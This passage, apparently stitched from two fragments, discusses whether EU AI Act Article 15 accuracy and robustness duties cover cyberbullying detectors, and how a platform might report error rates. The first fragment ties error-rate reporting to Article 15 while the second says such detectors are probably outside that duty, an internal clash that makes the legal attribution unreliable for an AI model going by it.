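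The duty applies to the platform, not to the company that supplied its detector. Article 15 doesn't define the error rate, so a platform that automatically removed 1,000 messages and restored 20 of them after appeals could report a rate of 2%. That figure would include only the false positives that users successfully challenged, and would leave out any disguised insults that the detector missed.

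Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion". But the Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and does not include the moderation of comments or chats.

An ordinary cyberbullying detector on a social media platform is therefore probably outside this duty. The duty could cover a detector that an employer used to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, because that use is on the list. The entry on monitoring students covers only prohibited behaviour during tests, so it wouldn't apply to a filter on a school's chat system. The law doesn't require even high-risk systems to be immune to attacks, only to have appropriate measures against them.
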